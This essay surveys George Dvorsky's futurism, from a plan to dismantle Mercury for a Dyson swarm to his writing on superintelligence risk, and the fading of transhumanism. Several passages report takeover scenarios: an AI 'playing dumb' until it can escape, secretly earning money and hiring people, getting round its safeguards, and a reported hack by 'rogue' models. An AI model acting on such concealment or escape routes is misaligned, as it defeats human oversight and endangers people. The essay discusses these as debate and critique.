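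The machinery's melting point therefore limits how much power the builders can use, and so how fast they can work. A hot surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so halving the temperature makes the job take sixteen times as long. The critique assumes that half of the energy on the surface lifts material and half becomes heat, which gives these minimum times:

| Surface temperature | What happens there | Shortest time to dismantle Mercury |
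|---|---|---|
| 4,000 K | The best heat-resistant material melts | about 50 years |
| 3,000 K | Iron and silicate rock boil | about 170 years |
| 2,000 K | Iron and silicate rock melt | about 850 years |
| 1,000 K | The ground stays solid | about 14,000 years |

The second row is close to Knapp's figure by coincidence. The plan in Dvorsky's essay would take longer, because only a tenth of its energy goes into lifting. If most of the rest became heat, each of these durations would be several times longer. The builders therefore couldn't finish in forty years unless they kept the heat off the planet.

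Sandberg had already acknowledged that the heating would be "major", but added that boiling the planet and catching the condensing dust might be a good way to lift its material. thequantummilkman considered other remedies, including tungsten barges on a sea of lava, and was pessimistic about most of them. Making the collectors lighter is more promising. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, pointed out to Sandberg that sunlight's pressure on foil weighing about 0.78 grams per square metre balances the sun's gravity, so the foil would stay in place without orbiting. A full sphere of such foil at Earth's distance would weigh about 2.2 × 10²⁰ kilograms, less than a thousandth of Mercury's mass and about a tenth of the asteroid belt's. Sandberg has since come to prefer this design, which he says would require only the biggest asteroids and leave Mercury intact.

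Dvorsky's dates have the least support of anything in the essay. He wrote that nanotechnology would probably supply the missing materials "in the coming decades", but in the next paragraph he supposed that both the materials and the robots might arrive within "the next half-decade or so". He may have meant half-century, which would fit his range of 25 to 50 years. Taken literally, the phrase meant around 2017, and the robots still do not exist in 2026.

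Armstrong's work belongs to what its practitioners call exploratory engineering, the study of whether known physics would allow a machine that nobody can build yet. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, defends the method with the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for spaceflight, 41 years before a rocket first got to space. It also treats Armstrong and Sandberg's paper as a striking example, but says that such work shows a plausible route given enough resources, not when anyone will take it. Dvorsky took the route from Armstrong and added a starting date. Epoch AI also says that almost nobody has estimated how hard a Dyson sphere would be to develop, even with a vast workforce of AI systems.

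### Carrico's objection

Dale Carrico, the former Betterhumans columnist who was by 2012 a fierce critic of the movement, attacked the essay that March on his blog, Amor Mundi. He did no calculations, but argued that technology develops through struggles between people with different stakes in it, and that nobody can deduce the outcome from a few starting assumptions. In his view, futurists ignore most of what decides such struggles and then take this as a sign of their superior "realism". He called Dvorsky a "faith-based futurologist" and compared the five steps to a well-known joke about a business plan whose middle step is a row of question marks.

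The post is abusive, and some of it is weak. Carrico doubted that people 25 to 50 years later would seem any more technologically advanced than people had 25 to 50 years earlier, which already looks much too gloomy. But the main argument would hold even if every number in the essay were right, because Dvorsky did not discuss who would pay for the swarm, who would own it or who could refuse to have it built. Carrico noted that Americans had not managed to put solar panels on their own roofs, although they had the panels and good reasons to use them.

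Carrico also called the essay "dishonest and irresponsible", saying it distracted people from climate change. There is little sign that it did. Vice's article used the plan to make fun of people who object to wind turbines, and Boyle moved from discussing Mercury to the need to stop relying on oil while there was still oil left to build a replacement.

Dvorsky did invite the charge, however, by beginning with the Earth's dwindling resources and ending with the claim that, given the planet's worsening condition, "we may have no other choice". Yet collectors with about the area of Switzerland, orbiting at Earth's distance from the sun and working at one-third efficiency, would match all the energy humanity now uses, before any losses in transmission. That area is less than a trillionth of a full sphere. A reader of the IEET's copy of the essay similarly pointed out that a small part of the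 swarm could power thousands of starship flights each year.

Only Dvorsky's other reason requires anything on the scale of a planet. He thought a civilization after the Singularity might have an insatiable demand for computing power, which it might use to simulate its ancestors or to create as many happy experiences as possible. This may persuade people who already share his transhumanist expectations, but it is unrelated to a shortage of energy on Earth.

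Dvorsky does not appear to have answered Carrico. The nearest thing to a reply to his other critics came on April 6, in the IEET's *NASA contacts George Dvorsky about his Dyson Sphere concept* (2012). After the bad press, Philip Metzger, who led a planetary soils laboratory at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, had written to him. The IEET announced that "NASA agrees" with his timetable, though a message from one researcher does not commit the agency. Metzger was interested in what he called "bootstrapping a solar system civilization", according to Gizmodo's *White House Seeks Advice on Bootstrapping a Solar System Civilization*. This means getting energy, raw materials and equipment from space because launching everything from Earth costs too much. Like Armstrong's plan, it involves reinvestment, but it does not require dismantling a planet.

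### From the blog to io9

io9 republished the essay in April 2012. An anonymous user of a role-playing game forum linked to it on April 17, in *How to build a Dyson sphere in 5 steps* (2012). The next day the blogger hmelman (2012) quoted it and added, "Not going to happen, but an entertaining read."

That June, io9 introduced Dvorsky as its new staff writer covering futurism, culture and science, joking that it had installed his brain implant. (The IEET's biographical note calls him a contributing editor.) The announcement described his work for the IEET and listed his specialties, including human enhancement, artificial intelligence and the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It said that Forbes, among other publications, had covered his work, but not what Forbes had written. It did not mention the Dyson sphere essay, and the timing alone does not show that the essay helped him get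 the job.

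## Writing about artificial intelligence and the future at io9 and Gizmodo

Dvorsky has worked for io9 and Gizmodo ever since. According to his Gizmodo author page, he rose from io9 to senior science reporter. In May 2026 the page still listed two current titles for him, "Senior Editor, Science" above the biography and "deputy editor" within it. One of them is probably out of date.

His subjects changed as well. In 2014 he spoke at Moogfest, a festival of music and technology, and he advised National Geographic on its 2017 documentary drama *Year Million*. Transhumanist themes filled his early journalism but thinned out year by year. In *What Ever Happened to the Transhumanists?*, the 2022 essay in which he also explained his conversion, he wrote that he "barely" covered the subject any more. He had turned to spaceflight and its commercialization, which "continues to scratch my futurist itch".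 (The Australian reprint has him working "at Gizmodo or later with Gizmodo", apparently because someone replaced the name io9 throughout.)

Between 2013 and 2021 he also wrote repeatedly about artificial intelligence, nearly always as a danger.

### An accident before the superintelligence

In *How Much Longer Before Our First AI Catastrophe?* (2013), Dvorsky argued that the first disaster would come from narrow AI, a system that beats people at one task but has no common sense about anything else. He cited three incidents. In 1988, a Cornell student released a program to measure the size of the internet, and it copied itself onto thousands of computers and disrupted them for days. In 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by about 1,000 points within minutes, and automated traders made the fall worse by selling faster than anyone could follow. In 2011, IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson, which beat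 the best human players of *Jeopardy!*, answered "Toronto" in the category "U.S. Cities".

Software can therefore spread further than its author meant, act before people can react, and fail in ways its makers did not foresee. Dvorsky reasoned that if such programs ran power grids, nuclear plants and markets, something terrible could happen before anyone understood it. The incidents show how a catastrophe could happen but give little evidence of how likely one is, and the 1988 program had no intelligence at all.

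Dvorsky wrote that the first catastrophe was "still several decades off", but that by the 2040s, "if not sooner", the world's infrastructure would be connected enough to be vulnerable.

The vulnerability came sooner than Dvorsky expected. He had thought it would take until about the 2040s, but *Bill Gates's New Message About AI Doom Isn't What You Might Think* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Gates told the *New York Times* in September 2026 that the ability to scramble bank accounts and shut down the electric grid by cyberattack "exists today". Gates was describing a capability, not an event. *An AI-Powered News Site Scooped Human Journalists. Now What?* (Wright, 2026), published that August, mentions a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, by "rogue OpenAI models". That is close to the small, containable accident Dvorsky hoped would come first and serve as a warning. But he was wrong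 about the kind of machine. He expected specialized systems without common sense, and the models that cause concern in 2026 are general-purpose.

### How a machine might outrun its makers

Dvorsky worried more about superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking. In *How Artificial Superintelligence Will Give Birth To Itself*, he explained how one might arise from something much weaker.

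1. Designing AI is itself an intellectual task, so a sufficiently capable AI can do it.
2. If the AI improves its own design, it also becomes better at designing, and the next improvement comes more easily.
3. The cycle can run at the speed of a computer, without waiting for human researchers.

He thought the change would most likely start with an expert system told to improve its own intelligence, or with a group of specialized systems that design others. He left open whether it would be fast or slow.

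His two interviewees were more certain that it would be fast. James Barrat, who wrote *Our Final Invention*, warned that an AI nearing human level might "play dumb" until it knew enough to escape. The economist James D. Miller also expected a quick rise, but gave four reasons why it might not happen. The AI's code might make it unwilling to change itself. It might need so much hardware that it could not get more for a while. It might be a copy of a human brain, which nobody would understand well enough to edit. Or it might refuse to alter its ultimate goals, because a machine with different goals would be worse at achieving the current ones. Miller acknowledged that an AI could keep its goals and still make itself faster.

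Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described a route that needs no self-improvement. He told Dvorsky in io9's *Can we build an artificial superintelligence that won't kill us?* that computers might keep getting cheaper for years before anyone worked out the software for general intelligence. Once someone did, there would be enough spare hardware to run more copies of the AI than there are people.

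The novelist Ramez Naam disputed the second step of the argument in a debate with Dvorsky, *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?* (2014). Naam agreed that smarter-than-human machines were possible, but argued that many important problems are so hard that exponentially more computing power brings only steady progress. Drug research, for example, has slowed even as its tools have improved. If designing minds is like that, each improvement takes more work than the last and the cycle slows. Naam added that corporations already have superhuman abilities and try to grow, yet none has entered a cycle of accelerating self-improvement.

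Dvorsky replied that he was "still on the fence" about a fast take-off. This was a retreat from *The Worst Lies You've Been Told About the Singularity*, where he had described a single system suddenly racing ahead while everyone else stood by. But he remained "absolutely convinced" that superintelligence would come eventually, and said that whether it took decades or centuries made little difference to the argument. He also agreed with Naam that the word "Singularity" had too many meanings and should be retired.

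Dvorsky's more original idea was that people were most likely to die as "collateral damage" in a fight between rival AIs. This scenario requires several AIs of roughly equal strength, so it fits a slow take-off much better than one in which a single system far surpasses the others.

### Rules, boxes and values

Isaac Asimov's fictional robots obey three laws. They must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey orders unless doing so would break the first law, and must protect themselves unless doing so would break either of the first two. Asimov still maintained in 1981 that these laws were the only way rational people could deal with robots. In *Why Asimov's Three Laws Of Robotics Can't Protect Us*, Dvorsky objected that the laws do not properly define "human" or "robot", that a robot can break them unknowingly if someone withholds information from it, and that a superhuman AI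 could probably rewrite them.

He then put the question to two AI theorists. Ben Goertzel answered that Asimov wrote the laws to fail in interesting ways, and that rules can only guide a mind that already has some ethical sense. Louie Helm, MIRI's deputy director, called the laws adversarial and rejected rule-based ethics altogether. He compared its remaining defenders to believers in intelligent design, a comparison that is unfair to one of the main traditions in moral philosophy.

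Dvorsky reported that Goertzel and Helm were "on the same page" about how to make AI safe. They agreed that nobody yet knew how, but they disagreed about what to do next. Goertzel wanted to build primitive general AIs and learn about their ethics by experiment, just as people invented language without first having a theory of it. Helm thought researchers understood too little to solve the problem through engineering, and wanted them to turn the philosophical questions into mathematics first. Dvorsky did not address whether it is safe to learn by building, which is a central question in the subject.

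The blogger at Rad Geek People's Daily wrote that it would be evil to program the laws into an intelligent robot, and that Dvorsky and Goertzel were wrong to treat the problem as one of loopholes. Dvorsky had in fact asked Goertzel and Helm whether the laws were prejudiced against robots. Goertzel agreed that they were, and Helm replied that nobody should build a robot with moral standing. But Dvorsky did not pursue the point, which is surprising because he had already suggested that advanced AI might one day count as a person.

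Muehlhauser told Dvorsky that keeping an AI off the internet would help during development, but that its owners would be tempted to release it to make money, and other teams might be less careful. He said greater intelligence would not make an AI kinder, because a system can be very good at pursuing almost any goal, including raising a company's share price. Dvorsky then asked what might go wrong if people succeeded in giving machines their present values. Muehlhauser said he shuddered to think of a superintelligence with even the most progressive values of ancient Greece. He preferred to program the machine to learn what it ought to value, but admitted that such proposals were at an early stage and that he was "pretty pessimistic".

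Dvorsky returned to the problem in Gizmodo's *Everything You Know About Artificial Intelligence is Wrong*, published in March 2016 during the Go match between Google's AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. Stuart Armstrong, the source of the Dyson plan, told him that simple fixes rely on a word such as "respect", and all the difficulty lies in defining it. Armstrong's Oxford colleague Peter McIntyre compared people to mice, saying that we understand that mice want food and shelter but still don't want them in the house.

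McIntyre's comparison is a counterargument to the AI researcher Richard Loosemore, whom Dvorsky also cited. Loosemore thought that a machine would be too illogical to be dangerous if it knew its destructive goal was a design error and pursued it anyway. But a machine could know what someone wanted and not care, without being illogical. It would need a reason to care, which its designers would have failed to give it.

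### Calculators and consciousness

Dvorsky opened the 2016 article with a good prediction but argued for it poorly. He wrote that computers already matched or exceeded people at chess, Go, stock trading and "conversations", and that because the brain is a physical machine, they would eventually excel at nearly everything. The claim about conversation was not true in 2016.

Greg Fish, who had also criticized the Dyson plan, replied in *when every myth you're trying to debunk isn't actually wrong…* (2016) that games and trading have narrow rules and well-defined right answers. He argued that a program would fail at any task its makers had not trained it for, while a person would work it out. This was a fair description of the software of the time, but Fish also predicted that AI was "on track to be a glorified calculator, search engine, and workflow supervisor". By 2026 a single language model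 could hold a conversation, write software and attempt tasks it had not been specifically trained for, so Dvorsky's forecast has held up far better than the evidence he gave for it.

He was less careful about consciousness. In *The Worst Lies* he wrote that a superintelligence probably wouldn't be conscious, though someone might design it to be, or it might redesign itself. In 2016 he cited Murray Shanahan, a roboticist at Imperial College London, who thought that human-level AI doesn't need consciousness but that a machine might have both. Dvorsky offered no support in the article for his own stronger claim that an AI which seemed conscious would be "no more aware of itself than a rock or a calculator".

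### "Our final undoing"

The 2016 article listed "We will be destroyed by artificial superintelligence" among its myths because nobody could be sure it would happen. But Dvorsky began *How an Artificial Superintelligence Might Actually Destroy Humanity* (2021) by declaring himself "confident that machine intelligence will be our final undoing". He did not explain the change, but the pandemic may have contributed, since he took covid as proof that people cope badly with global catastrophes.

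He was answering people who accept that superintelligence is possible but doubt that it would have the means or the motive to kill everyone. For the motive, he relied on badly specified goals. Asked for an efficient way to collect solar energy, a machine might use up the whole planet to build one enormous array. (Dvorsky had of course once recommended this treatment for Mercury.)

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy suggested that an AI could earn money by trading stocks, playing poker or writing, rent computing power, and secretly hire people with cryptocurrency. Dvorsky's example was a swarm of self-replicating molecular machines that strips the oxygen from the atmosphere. Yampolskiy's scenario is more convincing because everything in it except the AI already existed, whereas Dvorsky's requires a technology that nobody has built. Both scenarios show that a hostile machine might find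 a way to do harm, but not that it probably will, so Dvorsky is much more confident than his argument justifies.

Dvorsky did not expect teaching morality to AI to help. Susan Schneider, a philosopher of AI, told him that programmers would need a good moral theory and that ethicists do not agree on one. He concluded that a worldwide ban on developing AI close to superintelligence was "unlikely but probably necessary". He had wanted cloning and animal uplift to be regulated, not prohibited. In 2014 he had told Naam that a ban on AI would be hard to get because companies would compete to build stronger systems and armies would start an arms race.

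Robert J. Marks, an engineering professor at Baylor University, called the essay "one of the most irresponsible pieces about AI" of the previous five years. Marks argued in Mind Matters' *Chicken Little AI Dystopians* that computers only follow algorithms, and that understanding, sentience and creativity are not algorithmic, so AI would always remain a tool. He said safeguards would make it acceptably safe, as circuit breakers did for electricity.

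Even if Marks is right about understanding, a machine can do damage without it, and Dvorsky had said for years that there would be "nobody home" in a superintelligence. The comparison with electricity also leaves out his worry that an AI, unlike an electric current, might look for ways around its safeguards. An attack by models that a reporter could describe as "rogue" is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI will never be more than a tool.

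The essay also discusses why astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations. Manuel Alfonseca, a Spanish computer scientist, told Dvorsky that some people suspect superintelligent AIs have replaced them all and have no interest in contacting lower forms of life. The extinction of those civilizations would not be enough to explain the silence, because the machines would remain and would also have to stay inconspicuous. Miller had told Dvorsky that an AI with advanced nanotechnology would probably expand at almost the speed of light and absorb everything in its path. If Miller is right, the lack of any visible sign is evidence that no such machine has arisen nearby.

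### Uploads and implants

In *The Worst Lies*, Dvorsky rejected some transhumanists' hope of escaping the danger by joining the machines. He expected implants and uploading to develop much more slowly than AI, mostly for ethical reasons, leaving people as "bystanders". He also quoted the futurist Michael Anissimov, who warned that greatly increasing a person's intelligence could drive them insane.

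He was more hopeful about uploading by 2020, when, according to Mind Matters' *Epitaph for Transhumanism* (2022), he argued that people should move into supercomputers to escape "an increasing array of existential and catastrophic risks". The two positions are compatible if the risks are plagues or asteroids. But uploaded people would be no safer from a hostile AI that arrived first, and might be easier for it to reach. In his 2021 essay he repeated Bostrom's speculation that a machine told to maximize happiness might upload people and make them relive the same five pleasant seconds forever.

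Elon Musk has said that Neuralink, his brain-implant company, could help protect people from malign AI. Dvorsky remained unconvinced. In 2022 he wrote that he thought Musk was wrong, but he called this "another story" and did not elaborate. His earlier objection still applies, because an implant cannot protect anyone if superintelligence arrives first.

### What happened to the transhumanists

In the 2022 essay, Dvorsky placed the movement's high point around February 2011, when *Time* put "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal" on its cover. Eleven years later he could hardly hear it above the "background noise", and he asked friends and a critic why.

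Anders Sandberg thought much of the technology had become normal, since people carry computers everywhere and gene therapy and RNA vaccines exist. But the desire to deliberately pursue a transhuman future had not spread with it, and war, the 2008 financial crisis and climate change had made people pessimistic. Natasha Vita-More, the head of Humanity+, said the public now discusses cryonics and uploading without needing the movement's name. The novelist PJ Manney, who sits on the IEET's board with Dvorsky, was harsher, blaming transhumanists' "narcissistic demands" and their failure to consider consequences. Dvorsky pointed to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, government spying and racist policing software as reasons people had come to distrust technology.

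Dvorsky accepted that transhumanism faded partly because its ideas succeeded and partly because its members were naive. The second explanation gives those members more to regret, and he conceded that many of them were "uncritical and starry-eyed."

Sandberg saw the transhumanist movement mainly as a set of intellectual salons where people found problems that they later worked on professionally. Bostrom took up existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's future, and Eliezer Yudkowsky "refined thinking about AI that led to the AI safety community forming". Sandberg also credited transhumanist "cryptoanarchists" with laying the groundwork for cryptocurrency. He is a longstanding member judging his own movement, but Dvorsky's articles support him on AI, because Dvorsky had been taking his arguments from Bostrom, Yudkowsky and MIRI since 2013.

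Nigel Cameron, who has opposed transhumanism since the early 2000s, thought its naive picture of enormous change became less interesting once distinct problems such as privacy, automation and gene editing appeared, but he still found it frightening. He objected to the idea that everything important about a person can be uploaded, which he called the "hollowing out of the human". He had also warned of a "new feudalism" in which whoever controls the money controls enhancement, and democracy dies. This warning is close to the fear of *Brave New World* that first drew Dvorsky into the movement. Cameron acknowledged that transhumanism had started interesting conversations, some of which united conservatives and progressives against it.

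Dvorsky concluded that transhumanists should first campaign for "full bodily, cognitive, and reproductive autonomy". The US Supreme Court had ended the constitutional right to abortion that June, and he thought it premature to praise better memories or longer lives while people lacked such basic rights. Opposition to covid vaccines also discouraged him, because he had often used vaccination to show that people already accept enhancement. These two concerns conflict, since people who refuse vaccines also appeal to bodily autonomy. He seems to have wanted to persuade them rather than compel them, as he paired the demand for autonomy with a call to champion "the merits of scientific discourse".

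BioEdge's *Whatever happened to transhumanism?* (2022) took the essay to mean that transhumanism had become normal and had not really declined. Mind Matters read it as a loss of faith, arguing that Dvorsky had embraced transhumanism as a religion and that now his "god appears to be failing". That reading has some merit, since the movement filled his life for years after he left the church, and he recalled that he "thought of little else". But he had joined it partly because he feared where it might lead, and he did not renounce it in the essay, which ended by calling its goals "worthwhile" and thanking transhumanists for starting the discussion.

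Three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Mind Matters also suggested that people were beginning to notice the limits of AI, an explanation Dvorsky had not considered. It reported that neural networks could not handle complex decisions and that bigger ones would not solve the problem.
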